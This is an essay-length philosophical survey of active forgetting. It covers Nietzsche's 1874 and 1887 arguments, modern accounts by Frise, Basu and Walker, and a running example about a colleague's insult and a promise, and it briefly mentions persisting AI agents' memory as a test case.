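# Active forgetting as a condition of agency: Nietzsche, Arendt, Ricoeur and later philosophy

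## What it means to call forgetting active

In philosophy, active forgetting is something a mind does, as opposed to the mere fading of memory. The term comes from the German philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche, who called forgetting a positive power that keeps much of what people live through out of consciousness in his 1887 essay *“Guilt,” “Bad Conscience,” and the Like*. Some later philosophers at least partly agree with him. They hold that a healthy agent forgets, and that without forgetting nobody could act, make promises, start afresh or live well with the past.

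People ordinarily think of forgetting as a failure. When they cannot recall a name, they complain of a bad memory. In *The Epistemology of Forgetting*, the philosopher Kourken Michaelian (2010) calls this the default view, on which human memory would be better if people forgot less. He traces it to the assumption that memory exists to preserve information, to everyday talk of memory failing, and to the habit of picturing the mind as a computer, in which losing stored data is always a fault. Psychologists are less inclined to see forgetting as a defect. In *Forgetting*, a one-page scientific definition, Della Sala and Cubelli (2021) treat it as a normal part of how memory works, essential for learning and abstract reasoning, and they class a lack of forgetting as abnormal.

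Forgetting can be normal, and even useful, without being active, just as erosion can improve a view without anything working to improve it. Writers on the subject mean different things by both "forgetting" and "active", so to understand the claim that forgetting is active, it helps to consider the two terms separately.

### Four things the word covers

Suppose a colleague told Marta at a staff meeting eight years ago that her work was second-rate. Her friends now say she has forgotten the insult. They could mean any of the following.

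1. The record no longer exists. Whatever trace the insult left in Marta's brain is gone. If somebody described the meeting to her she would hear it as news, and no reminder would bring anything back.
2. The record survives, but Marta cannot reach it. Asked about the meeting, she draws a blank. Years later she walks into the same room, sees the same table, and the sentence comes back to her.
3. Marta could reach the record, but it does not come to mind. She works beside the colleague all week and never thinks of the insult, though one question about that meeting would be enough to bring it back.
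4. The insult comes to mind and Marta sets it aside. She remembers it when the colleague applies to join her project, and she gives it no weight in her decision.

For short, the memory is destroyed, out of reach, dormant or set aside.

A destroyed memory and an inaccessible one usually feel the same to the person who has forgotten. Michaelian takes the distinction from the psychologists Tulving and Pearlstone, who in 1966 separated unavailable records from inaccessible ones. The French philosopher Paul Ricoeur similarly distinguished the effacement of traces from reserve forgetting. Michaelian thinks that most forgetting is loss of access. He relies on the psychologists Bjork and Vanderhuele, who point out that people can often recognise "forgotten" items at rates well above chance, relearn them faster than new ones, and recall them when the old surroundings return. This is good evidence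 that many such records survive, but weaker support for Bjork and Vanderhuele's suggestion that well-stored information stays in memory more or less for ever, because a memory that never returns could either have been destroyed or still be retrievable with the right cue.

Whether a memory is out of reach also depends on the reminders at hand. By Michaelian's definition, a person has forgotten something if she cannot retrieve it in response to relevant cues in her present environment. The psychologist John Wixted proposed a stricter test, which requires exactly the same cues as at an earlier time. Michaelian objects that the same cues hardly ever recur outside a laboratory, so we could almost never observe forgetting in ordinary life by this test.

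Dormant memories are harder to classify. At any moment people are failing to recall nearly everything they know, and it would be odd to say that they have forgotten it all. The philosopher Matthew Frise (2018), in *Forgetting*, builds a theory around this problem. On his account a person forgets something at a given time if and only if three conditions hold:

- she has learned it by then;
- she fails to bring it to mind from within, so that watching a film of the event does not count;
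- either she intends to bring it to mind by that time, or it is inaccessible to her.

Forgetting can come in degrees, depending on how far access fails or how inaccessible the memory is. The clause about intention covers cases like that of a man who resolves to phone a friend at noon but is busy and never thinks of it. Nothing in his memory is lost or blocked, but he has forgotten to call because he meant to remember and did not. The theory implies that Marta has not forgotten the dormant insult unless she had been meaning to raise it with the colleague that week.

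The moral philosopher Rima Basu (2022), in *The Importance of Forgetting*, counts more cases as forgetting. She includes archival forgetting, in which something sinks so far into the background that it functions as forgotten although one could still recall it, like the messages on the 137th page of an e-mail inbox. Ordinary speech supports Frise here, because if someone asked Marta whether she had forgotten the insult, she would remember it at once and say no. Basu's view is supported by the fact that a memory that never comes up troubles Marta's working life as little as one that has gone, at least until somebody reminds her.

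Frise and Basu disagree most about memories that someone sets aside. Frise holds that a person cannot have forgotten something while it is before her mind. Basu counts siloing as a form of forgetting, alongside archiving and total erasure. To silo a memory is to keep it from playing any part in one's inferences. Her examples include the embarrassing moment that a friend would like us to forget, and the doctor who meets a patient in a shop and should not bring up the patient's rash. She also cites the rule in American courts that excludes evidence gathered in violation of a defendant's rights, and concludes that people should forget what they had no right to learn. This stretches the word "forget" a good deal, since a judge who excludes a document may know perfectly well what was in it. But forgiveness often seems to require something like siloing. Basu observes that people who have been forgiven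 would have a fair complaint if the other person kept bringing up the wrong, and she infers that the forgiver must archive the misdeed or silo it. Whether siloing counts as forgetting matters less than whether it does what defenders of forgetting want forgetting to do.

### Three senses of "active"

In its plainest sense, "active" means *on purpose*. Camille Walker (2023), in her doctoral thesis in philosophy, *A Phenomenology of Forgetting*, argues that forgetting on purpose is possible. The obvious puzzle is that Marta apparently has to keep the insult in mind to intend to forget it, and as long as she keeps it in mind she has not forgotten it. Walker answers that the intending and the forgetting can happen at different times. Marta can form the intention today and fulfil it next month, helped by smaller actions such as deleting the e-mails about the meeting, moving to another office or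 turning her attention elsewhere whenever the thought arises. The forgetting has to come about partly through her trying. If she does nothing about her intention and then loses the memory through a blow to the head, she has not fulfilled it.

This shows that people can bring about forgetting, much as they can bring about sleep by drawing the curtains and lying down. It does not show that forgetting is itself an act, and Walker accepts that throwing away a keepsake is not yet forgetting. Her better example is a person who, without deliberating, turns away from an unwelcome memory at the edge of awareness before it has fully formed. Turning away is something the person does, but it may leave the memory only dormant. Walker says that if a painful memory stays accessible but never comes up, the person has merely been lucky so far. In her view, deliberate forgetting succeeds only if the memory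 is out of reach for at least as long as it would do harm.

She also amends Frise's theory to cover such cases. She replaces his talk of failing to access a memory with the neutral phrase "not accessing" it, and allows an intention *not* to bring the memory to mind to meet his last condition as well. On the amended theory, a person can forget something by keeping it out of mind as she intended.

Nietzsche instead meant a mechanism that serves a person without her intending it. He compared it to digestion, which also goes on without the eater's knowledge. Richard Elliott, in *What is ‘Active’ Forgetting in Nietzsche’s Genealogy II, 1?*, reads it as an unconscious or preconscious faculty. On his reading, it is active because it stops the content of some experiences from becoming conscious, so that in time the content loses its psychological effect. If Marta forgets the insult in this sense,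 she has not tried to and may never notice. Walker uses "passive forgetting" for effortless forgetting that serves what a person cares about, which is close to what Nietzsche calls active. She calls it passive because it takes no effort, while he calls it active because a power is at work.

Such a mechanism would presumably have to select in the person's favour to differ from decay that happens to do some good. Walker claims that it does, because people, broadly speaking, more readily forget what they care less about. Basu's own memories fit this claim poorly. She can feel her memories of her grandmother, who died half a lifetime ago, slipping away, yet she remembers the faculty meeting at which she was accidentally unmuted as vividly as on the day. Walker could reply that embarrassing memories last because people care how others see them, and she acknowledges that the correlation is imperfect.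 The fading memories of the grandmother are harder to explain. If the mechanism exists, it works roughly at best, and whether it exists is a question for psychology.

Forgetting is active in a third sense when somebody else imposes it. The anthropologist Paul Connerton gives several examples in an interview, Kastner, Najafi and Connerton (2011), *Historical Amnesias*. The Treaty of Westphalia, which ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648, required the warring parties to forgive and forget the damage they had done one another. Louis XVIII forbade any investigation of what had happened since 1789 when he took the French throne in 1814. The Athenians built an altar to Lethe, the goddess of forgetting, in their main temple on the Acropolis because they thought a city could not survive endless revenge. Connerton, who sorted forgetting into seven types, calls this one prescriptive forgetting and distinguishes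 it from repressive erasure, the coerced forgetting he associates with twentieth-century dictatorships.

A decree of either sort works on documents and speech. A government can burn a file or forbid people to mention what was in it, but it cannot make them forget it. Basu adds that even a campaign to wipe a person out of history, which the Romans practised under the name *damnatio memoriae*, needs at least one official who remembers what to destroy. Marta's employer might delete her complaint and instruct everyone to drop the matter, but the colleagues who had been in the room would still remember.

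Calling forgetting active in any of these senses is a claim about how it comes about, and doesn't settle who is to blame when somebody forgets something important. *On the Blameworthiness of Forgetting* (2018) argues that people sometimes control their forgetting, and that they can be responsible for it even when they don't control it.

### What is supposed to depend on it

Arguments for active forgetting appeal repeatedly to four goods: action, promising, self-renewal and a healthy relation to the past. The claim about action, in its simplest version, is that recalling too much of the past makes it hard to act. If every staff meeting reminded Marta of all the earlier ones, she would find it hard to attend to the current business, let alone decide anything. Keeping a promise takes memory, but Nietzsche thinks promising also requires forgetting, because a mind must be clear of most of its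 experiences before it has room to plan ahead and bind itself.

Self-renewal means becoming in some respect a different person. Connerton suggests that people who take up a new political allegiance or sexual identity may do well to discard memories of the old attachment, and he wonders how Saint Augustine could have borne to think for long about his life before his conversion. In a healthy relation to the past, old wrongs and failures do not govern the present. Basu cites a man with hyperthymesia, a rare condition in which people recall their own past in extraordinary detail, who reports that he has had to learn to forgive without help from forgetting. His case suggests that forgetting makes forgiveness easier but is not necessary for it.

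How strongly these goods depend on forgetting is a separate question, and the arguments about it depend on a distinction between two kinds of necessity. Something is *constitutively* necessary for agency if nothing could be an agent without it. Having aims is a plausible example, since a thing that aimed at nothing would not be an agent, however sophisticated it was. Something is *instrumentally* necessary if agents with certain limits need it to do well. People need sleep in this way because their bodies are such that they act badly without it, but the idea of an agent that never sleeps is not contradictory.

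Michaelian's claim about forgetting is explicitly instrumental. He argues that human beings need to forget because they can process only a limited amount of information, and he grants that a creature with unlimited capacity might not need to. Others seem to make a stronger claim. Basu quotes the scholar Björn Krondorfer's remark that "without forgetting, there would be no future", which sounds like a claim about any agent. The accompanying example is Ireneo Funes, a Jorge Luis Borges character whose perfect memory traps him in the past. But Funes is a human being with only his memory enhanced, and his troubles might come from the mismatch between his memory and his other faculties. To support the stronger claim, one would have to show that an agent without human limits would still need to forget.

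That is why the question arises for persisting AI agents, which act over many sessions and carry a memory from one to the next. Their stored records need not fade with time, so their developers have to decide whether to delete anything, put it out of reach, leave it dormant or set it aside. Such agents also have limits, which may differ from human ones, so we can use them to ask whether each of the four goods depends on forgetting as such or only does so for creatures like Marta.

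## Nietzsche in 1874: action needs a limited view of the past

Nietzsche first argued for forgetting in a polemic published in 1874, before the 1887 essay. Ian Johnston translates its title as *On the Use and Abuse of History for Life* (2010), and other translators use *On the Uses and Disadvantages of History for Life*. Nietzsche uses "history" to mean both historical scholarship and the habit of seeing everything, oneself included, as the outcome of a past. He thought educated Germans had far too much of both.

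Nietzsche was criticising the Germany of his own time. *Nietzsche's Quarrel with History* (Ratner-Rosenhagen, 2022) describes a newly unified German Empire that was putting up museums and monuments to give itself a national culture, while its scholars remade the humanities as branches of historical science. Nietzsche, then twenty-nine, also had personal reasons for impatience. Philologists had attacked his first book partly for its weak grounding in that science, and only two students enrolled in his course at Basel in the autumn of 1873. Ratner-Rosenhagen warns against treating the essay as a programme for other times and places, but its first section, which contains most of the argument about forgetting, makes claims about every living thing.

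### From the herd to the horizon

Nietzsche begins with a grazing herd that eats, rests and digests with no notion of yesterday. He calls this way of living *unhistorical*. A man who envies the animals' contentment asks one of them why it never talks about its happiness. The animal would like to answer that it always forgets at once what it meant to say, but it has already forgotten this answer too. The man is then surprised that he himself cannot learn to forget, and that past moments keep coming back to disturb later ones. Small children live in much the same way as the animals until they learn the words "it was".

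Neymeyr (2020), in *Kommentar zu Nietzsches Unzeitgemässen Betrachtungen*, compares this opening with passages from Arthur Schopenhauer, who called animals slaves of the present. Schopenhauer thought a people ignorant of its own history was similarly limited. Nietzsche keeps the contrast between animals and humans but finds something to envy in the animal's condition.

Neymeyr reports a flaw in the fable that the scholar Hubert Thüring identified. The fable gives the animal language and something like a human consciousness, and an animal with those would not enjoy the happiness of forgetting. If it really forgot everything, it would not know that it forgot and would have no wish to answer. The flaw matters because an animal that never had a past in view is a poor model for a person who puts one out of view. Martin Heidegger and Karl Jaspers both complained in the 1930s that Nietzsche used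 "unhistorical" for both conditions. Near the end of the essay, he gives a definition that fits only people: the unhistorical is "the art and the power of being able to forget" and of enclosing oneself within a limited horizon. This is a skill of drawing limits, which Nietzsche does not yet describe as a separate faculty of the mind, as he would in 1887.

Nietzsche next imagines the most extreme case, a person with no power to forget. Such a person would see everything as always turning into something else. He would stop believing in his own being, lose himself in this stream of becoming, and in the end hardly dare to lift a finger. Nietzsche calls him a true pupil of Heraclitus, the early Greek philosopher who, according to Aristotle, held that everything we perceive is in flux. Nietzsche concludes that all action requires forgetting.

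Nietzsche also compares someone who felt everything historically to a person who never slept, and to an animal that had to live by chewing the same cud over and over. Waking and cud-chewing are healthy in themselves, and the harm comes from doing nothing else. The comparisons therefore fit the thesis he goes on to state, that there is a degree of sleeplessness, rumination or historical sense at which a person, a people or a culture comes to harm and finally perishes. Just before this thesis, however, he makes a much stronger claim, that one can live almost without memory, as an animal shows, but nobody can live at all without forgetting. Only the imagined man could support that claim, since the comparisons show only that too much memory is harmful.

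A horizon, the line between what a living thing sees clearly and what stays dark, protects it from too much past. Nietzsche states as a general law that a living thing can become healthy, strong and fertile only within a horizon. It fails if it can't draw one for itself, or if it is too self-absorbed to live within somebody else's. His example of success is a man whose horizon is as narrow as an Alpine valley. This man may be unjust in every judgement and think he is the first person to have each of his experiences, yet he is in excellent health. A fairer and more learned man falls ill because the lines of his horizon keep shifting and he can't escape his scruples long enough to want anything strongly.

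*Nietzsche's Ethics of History* (1994) argues that the essay rests on a definite view of human needs and capacities. Many other readers think Nietzsche denies that knowledge of human nature can last. The law of the horizon supports the paper's reading, since Nietzsche presents it as true of every living thing at any time. Because the law is universal, it is also open to counterexamples, and Nietzsche comes close to giving one himself.

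### How much past a person can bear

Nietzsche says that the point at which history becomes harmful depends on how much *plastic power* a person has (Johnston writes "plastic force"). He defines this as the power to grow from within in one's own way, reshape and absorb what is past or foreign, heal wounds, make up for losses and rebuild broken forms. *Nietzsche on plastic force* traces the concept to the aesthetics of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Neymeyr mentions two possible sources: the poet Friedrich Schiller, who wrote of the plastic nature of man, and the historian Jacob Burckhardt, who wrote of an ability to make good any disturbance of inner harmony. "Plastic" therefore probably has the same sense as in "plastic arts", describing a power that gives form to material.

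Plastic power sets the limit because the past does harm when it stays in a person as foreign matter. Nietzsche often compares this to indigestion. Modern Germans, he says, drag around a great load of indigestible stones of knowledge, which they swallowed without hunger and which no longer moves them to act. An experience that someone has absorbed into his own life is not such a burden, however large. So how much a person remembers matters less than how much of it he cannot absorb. Some people, Nietzsche says, bleed to death from a single small injustice, as if from a scratch, while others come through terrible accidents, and even wicked deeds of their own, and soon regain a sort of quiet conscience. If Marta had little plastic power, she would do better to forget her colleague's insult, but if she had plenty, she could remember it word for word and use it, perhaps as a lesson in how not to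 criticise junior staff.

Nietzsche imagines the most powerful nature possible. The historical sense could never harm it, because it would draw in the whole past, its own and the most alien, and turn it into blood. It would forget only what it could not master. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that nobody can live at all without forgetting, because a nature that mastered everything would have nothing to forget. Nietzsche still gives it a closed and complete horizon, but a horizon that took in the whole past would not limit anything. He could answer that this nature is an ideal and that every actual being leaves something unmastered. In that case, people need to forget because their strength is limited.

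They might also be able to increase their strength. Gómez Zamora (2022) calls plastic power a product of discipline, though Nietzsche's mention of the strong roots of a person's innermost nature suggests it is closer to something innate. If discipline can increase plastic power, forgetting is not the only remedy for an overly burdensome past.

Nietzsche proposes that the historical and the unhistorical are equally essential to the health of a person, a people and a culture. He wanted people to forget and remember at the right times, and to know by instinct when to do each, rather than to forget as much as they could. Doolan, in *To Forget or To Remember?*, uses such passages against Ricoeur and the writer David Rieff, who both take Nietzsche to rank forgetting above remembering. Doolan is right that Nietzsche opposed general amnesia, and rightly cites his remark that human beings become human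 only through using the past for life. But in the same paragraph Nietzsche calls the capacity to feel unhistorically "more important and more basic", because anything healthy or great has to grow on top of it. This is compatible with his claim that both are essential, since the historical can be necessary and still depend on the unhistorical. The text therefore supports Ricoeur and Rieff more than Doolan allows.

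Because people need both remembering and forgetting, they can also have too little history. Ratner-Rosenhagen thinks this is the trouble with Americans today, many of whom live for the present without knowing how the past produced the inequalities around them. She offers this as a reason not to apply Nietzsche's diagnosis of too much history to the United States, but his general principle allows for too little history as well.

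### Three ways of using the past

Nietzsche distinguishes three kinds of history that can serve life, each suited to a different need. *Monumental* history is for someone who strives to do great things and finds no models among his contemporaries. It shows him that greatness was possible once and so may be possible again. A man who hopes to renew German culture can take heart that the Renaissance was the work of about a hundred men. To encourage him, the historian has to smooth over the differences between that age and this one and say little about causes. People can also use monumental history spitefully, praising the old masters to keep new ones down.

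*Antiquarian* history is for someone who preserves and reveres the past. He reads the walls, gates and festivals of his town like a diary of his own youth, and comes to feel that his existence is not an accident. The danger is that he cannot tell what matters from what doesn't, so he honours whatever is old and becomes hostile to whatever is new.

Monumental and antiquarian history both involve a good deal of forgetting. The monumental historian forgets long stretches of the past, and the antiquarian sees little beyond his own town. Nietzsche mainly objects to people who collect knowledge of the past for no purpose and so have no reason to leave anything out.

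In *critical* history, people under the pressure of a present need deliberately put part of the past on trial, examining it closely and condemning it to free themselves from it. A privilege, a caste or a dynasty may survive because people have forgotten how unjust it is. Forgetting ordinarily serves life, Nietzsche says, but from time to time people need to stop forgetting for a while.

Nietzsche doubts that we can ever break completely with the past. We still descend from the generations whose crimes we condemn. At best we train ourselves in new habits until they become a second nature, and so try to give ourselves, after the fact, a past we would rather have come from. Someone whose family taught him to despise outsiders can reject that lesson and still need years of practice before he treats them well without effort. Nietzsche warns that second natures are usually weaker than first ones,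 but he offers the consolation that every first nature was once a second.

### Why perfect recall might paralyse

Nietzsche's claim that all action needs forgetting depends heavily on his example of a man who cannot forget. This man might be unable to act for at least three reasons: he has too much information, he no longer believes in his own being, or he has lost the partiality that action needs. Nietzsche does not separate these explanations, but they are not equally convincing.

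Overload is the easiest to recognise. Nietzsche describes knowledge of the past streaming into modern people from inexhaustible sources, more than memory can take in. He says they protect themselves by taking everything lightly and getting rid of it quickly, until real events hardly make an impression on them. This is plausible as a description of distraction, but it concerns what comes to mind. A person could in principle retain every day of her life and recall only what her current task required. Overload also depends on capacity, which is why Michaelian, who argues from the same limit, claims only an instrumental need to forget.

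Nietzsche gives the loss of belief in one's own being only a sentence or two, so his argument takes more reconstruction. He seems to reason as follows. The man recalls every state of a thing together with the states before and after it, so he sees only change and never a finished thing. He likewise remembers so many versions of himself that none seems to be the real one. To act, however, a person has to see himself as someone who decides now and will still be there to carry the deed through. The man cannot do this, so he does nothing.

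The weak step in Nietzsche's argument is the one from perfect memory to seeing only change. Vividly remembering a thousand earlier states could just as well persuade the man that one person lived through them all. Memory is ordinarily among our best evidence that we have lasted, and somebody who forgot everything would have less reason to believe in his own being. People with ordinary memories have also reached the philosophical conclusion that everything flows, and plenty of them still act. Perhaps Nietzsche means that the man *feels* less solid, whatever he concludes. That would be a psychological claim about remembering, and an imagined case is weak evidence for it.

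Nietzsche has most to say about partiality. He describes a man seized by passion for a woman or a great idea. When this man looks back he is blind, and other people's voices reach him as meaningless noise. He can no longer value many things he once valued, because he hardly feels them. His memory keeps circling the same point and is too tired to leave it. In this state he acts, forgetting most things in order to do one thing and loving his deed far more than it deserves. Neymeyr quotes an 1873 notebook entry in which Nietzsche names the unhistorical powers as forgetting and delusion, and in this man's case delusion seems to matter at least as much as forgetting.

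The opposite figure is the person Nietzsche calls *super-historical*, who has learned from many examples that every great event began in this kind of blindness. Most people, Nietzsche supposes, would refuse to live through the last ten or twenty years again, some of them because they hope the next twenty will be better. The super-historical person refuses because he thinks ten more years could teach him nothing that the last ten did not. He no longer feels tempted to take part in history, because he sees that his own commitments would be as blind as everyone else's. He need not have an exceptional memory to be disabled in this way. Nietzsche concedes that such people are wiser than others, and claims only that the others have more life.

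Nietzsche's claim that action needs partiality is fairly convincing for some deeds. His examples are an artist's picture, a field marshal's victory and a people's freedom. These are long undertakings at poor odds, and few people would begin them after weighing everything fairly. The claim is much less convincing for action in general, since ordinary acts such as returning a phone call don't require blinding passion. Such passion can also harm great deeds, because it makes Nietzsche's passionate man deaf to warnings, and a field marshal who can't hear warnings is likely to lose.

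Where partiality does help, forgetting is only one way to get it. Monumental history produces it through remembering. A person can also know the case against her plan well and decide to stop going over it. She needs the rival considerations to stop influencing her for a time, which can happen while she still remembers them. Nietzsche's own description points this way, because the passionate man has not obviously forgotten any facts, but they no longer move him.

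### The injustice of the active person

If action requires this kind of blindness, Nietzsche appears to license injustice. A man who has abandoned his family could plead that his work demands a closed horizon. Nietzsche does not deny the charge, and calls the passionate man's state the most unjust in the world, narrow and ungrateful towards the past. He says the active person is unjust to what lies behind him and recognises only one right, the right of what is about to come into being. He builds on Goethe's maxim that the person who acts is always without conscience (*gewissenlos*) and that only the onlooker has one. Nietzsche adds, with a pun, that the person who acts is also without knowledge (*wissenlos*).

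Nietzsche replies that this blind condition is the source of the unjust deed, but even more of every just one, and that no people ever won its freedom without first wanting it in this way. The reply has some force, because a reformer who gave full weight to every inherited right and old custom would probably never abolish any of them. Nietzsche makes a similar point about antiquarian reverence, which leads people to feel that replacing anything ancient is presumptuous or even criminal. Ruling out the blindness altogether would prevent many just deeds along with the unjust ones.

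The reply offers much less to the victim of a particular deed. If just and unjust deeds come from the same blindness, that blindness cannot justify either kind, and a person acting in it cannot tell which he is committing. Somebody eventually has to look at what the horizon shut out. Critical history could do this, since it brings forgotten injustices to light. But Nietzsche makes life, not justice, the judge in critical history, and he says that life's verdicts are always unjust, though he thinks justice would mostly reach the same ones.

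Nietzsche was also less troubled by the harm involved than most readers will be. He counts a quick recovery from one's own wicked acts among the signs of great plastic power. Ratner-Rosenhagen points out that for him the goal of humanity lay in its highest examples, and that the masses interested him only as poor copies of great men, obstacles to them or their tools. His essay gives no reason why the person who caused an injury may forget it first, though a reader who gives the injured person equal weight will want one.

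## Nietzsche in 1887: forgetting, promising and resentment

In *On the Genealogy of Morality*, published thirteen years after his essay on history, Nietzsche described forgetting as a faculty of the mind with its own function, opposed by another faculty, memory. The second of the book's three essays on the origins of moral ideas begins with promises. Nietzsche says that nature has set itself a paradoxical task with human beings, to breed an animal that may make promises. The task is paradoxical because this animal is forgetful and its health depends on forgetting.

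### A doorkeeper and a digestion

Nietzsche claims that forgetting is something the mind does. Superficial people, he says, take it for a mere *vis inertiae*, a force of inertia, and think impressions fade because nothing keeps them fresh. He probably means, among others, the "English psychologists" whom he attacks in the first essay. They held that people first praised unselfish acts because they profited from them, later forgot this reason, and so came to think such acts good in themselves. *Who Was Nietzsche's Genealogist?* (Millgram, 2007) notes that Nietzsche was paraphrasing a German, his former friend Paul Rée, and that he mocks the whole school for its interest in the inertia of habit and the chance linking of ideas.

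Nietzsche explains the claim with two comparisons. One is with digestion, which involves a thousand small processes that we never notice. He says that our experiences enter consciousness just as little while the mind is digesting them. He calls this *Einverseelung* ("taking into the soul"), a rare word modelled on *Einverleibung* ("taking into the body").

Nietzsche also compares active forgetting to a doorkeeper. It temporarily shuts the doors and windows of consciousness against the noise of the lower organs, which work with and against each other out of sight. This leaves a little *tabula rasa*, or clean slate, making room for something new, above all for "ruling, predicting, pre-determining". Nietzsche adds that our organism is an oligarchy, in which a few functions govern the rest. Those few could decide nothing if they had to attend to everything the others did. He concludes that without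 forgetting there could be no happiness, cheerfulness, hope, pride or real present.

The two comparisons suggest different outcomes for a memory. If Marta's mind only keeps her colleague's insult outside the door, her memory of it stays unchanged but dormant or out of reach. If her mind digests the insult, she may explain her work a little more carefully afterwards and have no separate memory of the insult left. Nietzsche combines the two by saying that the experience stays out of consciousness *during* digestion, so the closed door gives the mind time to finish digesting it.

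This explains why Nietzsche compares a person in whom the apparatus of forgetting breaks down to a dyspeptic, someone with chronic indigestion, and says that it is more than a comparison. Such a person is never *fertig* (German for "done") with anything. He may remember no more than other people do, but his experiences stay half-processed, so they keep occupying his attention as if they were still going on.

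Some of this may not count as forgetting. On Frise's account, people can forget only what they have learned, but Nietzsche's doorkeeper seems to stop much of our experience before we become aware of it. Elliott, who places the faculty below consciousness, accepts this consequence but doesn't apply it to every lapse. Someone who can't recall the name of an academic he met at last year's conference may simply have a weak memory, and Elliott thinks Nietzsche could agree.

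On Elliott's reading, the doorkeeper can deal with any sort of experience, but it acts only when a new one fits badly with what the person already values. Elliott imagines a self-confident man who has no remorse. Someone tries to make him feel guilty. He may forget the attempt before it disturbs him and carry on as he was, or the guilt may reach his consciousness and begin to change what he cares about.

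The example is disturbing because the man may really have done wrong. A faculty that screens out experiences that don't fit his present values will protect him from deserved reproaches as well as unfair ones, and he will never find out which they were. Nietzsche says that forgetting preserves mental order, rest and etiquette, but he does not mention truth.

### Suppression, obstruction or repression

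Nietzsche's word for the faculty is *Hemmungsvermögen*, which English translators have rendered differently. Carol Diethe, in the Cambridge edition of the *Genealogy*, writes "an active ability to suppress". Horace Samuel's 1913 version of the *Second Essay* has "a power of obstruction", and another older version has "faculty of check". Walter Kaufmann, whose translation Millgram uses, chose "faculty of repression".

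Kaufmann's choice may remind readers of Sigmund Freud, for whom repression pushes a painful wish or memory into the unconscious, where it stays active and causes symptoms. If Marta repressed the insult in this sense, it might give her headaches before staff meetings. Nietzsche describes nearly the opposite, a forgetting that is a sign of robust health and leaves the person free for other things. "Suppress" has a different drawback, since psychologists often use it for deliberately keeping something out of mind, and Nietzsche's faculty works without any effort the person notices.

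The most literal translation is "capacity for inhibition". Nietzsche owned a psychology book by the French physiologist Charles Richet in which inhibition, the holding back of one process by another, is a central idea. Richet thought the will itself was such a power, since it shows itself mostly in stopping or moderating reflexes. "Inhibition" therefore preserves the meaning Nietzsche needs, of an activity that is neither deliberate nor a flight from pain.

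But inhibition alone cannot explain why active forgetting is healthy, because shutting something in doesn't always quieten it. Later in the second essay, Nietzsche argues that instincts turn inwards when people cannot discharge them outwards. He thinks bad conscience began this way, when society confined people used to war and wandering, and they could direct their cruelty only at themselves. The explanation must therefore lie in what he calls digestion, but he says very little about how that works or why it sometimes fails.

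### One promise, from "I will" to the deed

This forgetful animal acquired a counter-device, memory, which can suspend forgetting in particular cases, namely when someone makes a promise. Nietzsche calls this kind of memory the *memory of the will*, and it consists in continuing to will what one once willed.

Suppose that in January Marta promises Tomas, a junior colleague, to read his whole manuscript in June. To promise this seriously, she needs several abilities that Nietzsche lists. She has to separate what happens by chance from what she can bring about, think in terms of causes, see June as if it were present, and know which steps lead to her goal. She has to calculate how long three hundred pages will take. She must also be able to count on herself, because she is vouching for the person she will be in June. Nietzsche says that people had to become regular and predictable, even in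 their own eyes, before they could answer for their future.

Over the next five months, the department moves to another building, Marta falls ill, and she decides to take on two projects of her own. Nietzsche says that a whole world of strange new things, circumstances and even other acts of will may come between the first "I will" and the deed without breaking the "long chain of the will". Marta can go most of the spring without thinking of Tomas or the promise, and if she couldn't, she would find it hard to do anything else.

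In June Marta might forget the promise altogether. Or she might remember the conversation in perfect detail but no longer care, in which case she has no memory of the will. A note in her diary could prevent the first failure but not the second. She might also read the manuscript in a bad temper because her promise has bothered her for weeks. Nietzsche excludes this case, because being stuck with one's word and unable to cope with it is another form of indigestion. The memory of the will is an active desire *not* to be rid of one's word. Marta has it if she still wants to read the manuscript because she undertook to, and does so.

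A promise thus has to overcome forgetting, but forgetting also clears Marta's mind so that she can look ahead to June. The paradox of the forgetful animal that promises is fairly mild, since Nietzsche never says that people must remember and forget the same thing. They have to remember a few commitments and forget most of the rest. It is harder to say what determines which experiences people remember and which they forget, and Nietzsche's opening section leaves this open.

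### A memory made by pain

Nietzsche argues that such a memory had to be burned into a forgetful animal. According to what he calls the oldest psychology on earth, only what goes on hurting stays in the memory, and he thinks that no one ever made a memory for human beings without blood, torture and sacrifice. He lists old German punishments, including stoning, breaking on the wheel, boiling in oil, and smearing the wrongdoer with honey and leaving him to the flies. Through such punishments, people finally remembered five or six "I will nots", which they had promised in exchange for the advantages of living in society.

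Nietzsche suggests that promising began with debt. A debtor who wanted to be believed pledged something he still possessed, such as his freedom, his wife or his own body, and an unpaid creditor could cut from that body as much flesh as seemed to match the debt. The threat gave the debtor a reason to remember the day of repayment. Nietzsche counts it as progress that under the Twelve Tables, the early code of Roman law, it did not matter whether the creditor cut off too much or too little.

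Nietzsche also counts ascetic practices such as fasting as training for memory. They make a few ideas unforgettable by freeing them from competition with all other ideas. On this view, even the harshest training of memory works partly by driving other things out.

Millgram finds the second essay's account of how pain created memory incoherent. An animal without a memory cannot learn from pain, since it won't remember the pain next time. He also thinks the second essay treats forgetting as easy, which clashes with the first. There, Nietzsche argues against the English psychologists that people could not have forgotten why they valued unselfish acts, because they experienced the usefulness of such acts every day. Millgram concludes that Nietzsche made these slips deliberately to display the absent-mindedness of the *Genealogy*'s narrator, a scholar who even breaks off in the second essay to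 wonder whether he has already said something.

These apparent contradictions have simpler explanations, although Nietzsche's joke about repeating himself does look deliberate. He describes early humans as dull, inattentive slaves of the mood of the moment. They could still have learned to avoid what hurt them, as dogs do, but they could not hold to an intention. A person can also easily forget a single experience but remember one that recurs every day, which fits the principle that only what continues to hurt stays in the memory.

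A better reason for doubt is the lack of evidence. Cruel penal codes don't show that punishment made anybody reliable, and Nietzsche places the decisive events in prehistory, from which no records survive. Millgram calls the account a Just So story. Nietzsche's own later remarks also make it less plausible that pain produced anything as admirable as a steady will. He says that punishment lengthens the memory and makes people more cautious and less trusting, but tames them without improving them. A debtor who pays because he remembers being punished may be glad to escape the debt as soon as he safely can. If so, he lacks the active desire not to let go that Nietzsche described earlier.

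### Is the sovereign individual an ideal?

Nietzsche closes part of this gap by describing the end of the process. Custom and the "social straitjacket" made people predictable, but he says this was only a means. The ripest fruit of the process, he says, is the *sovereign individual*, a person with an independent and lasting will who has outgrown the morality of custom and is entitled to make promises. Such a person promises rarely, slowly and with difficulty, and keeps his word even "in the face of fate". He honours his equals and despises those who promise without being able to answer for it. His awareness of his responsibility has become an instinct, which he calls his conscience.

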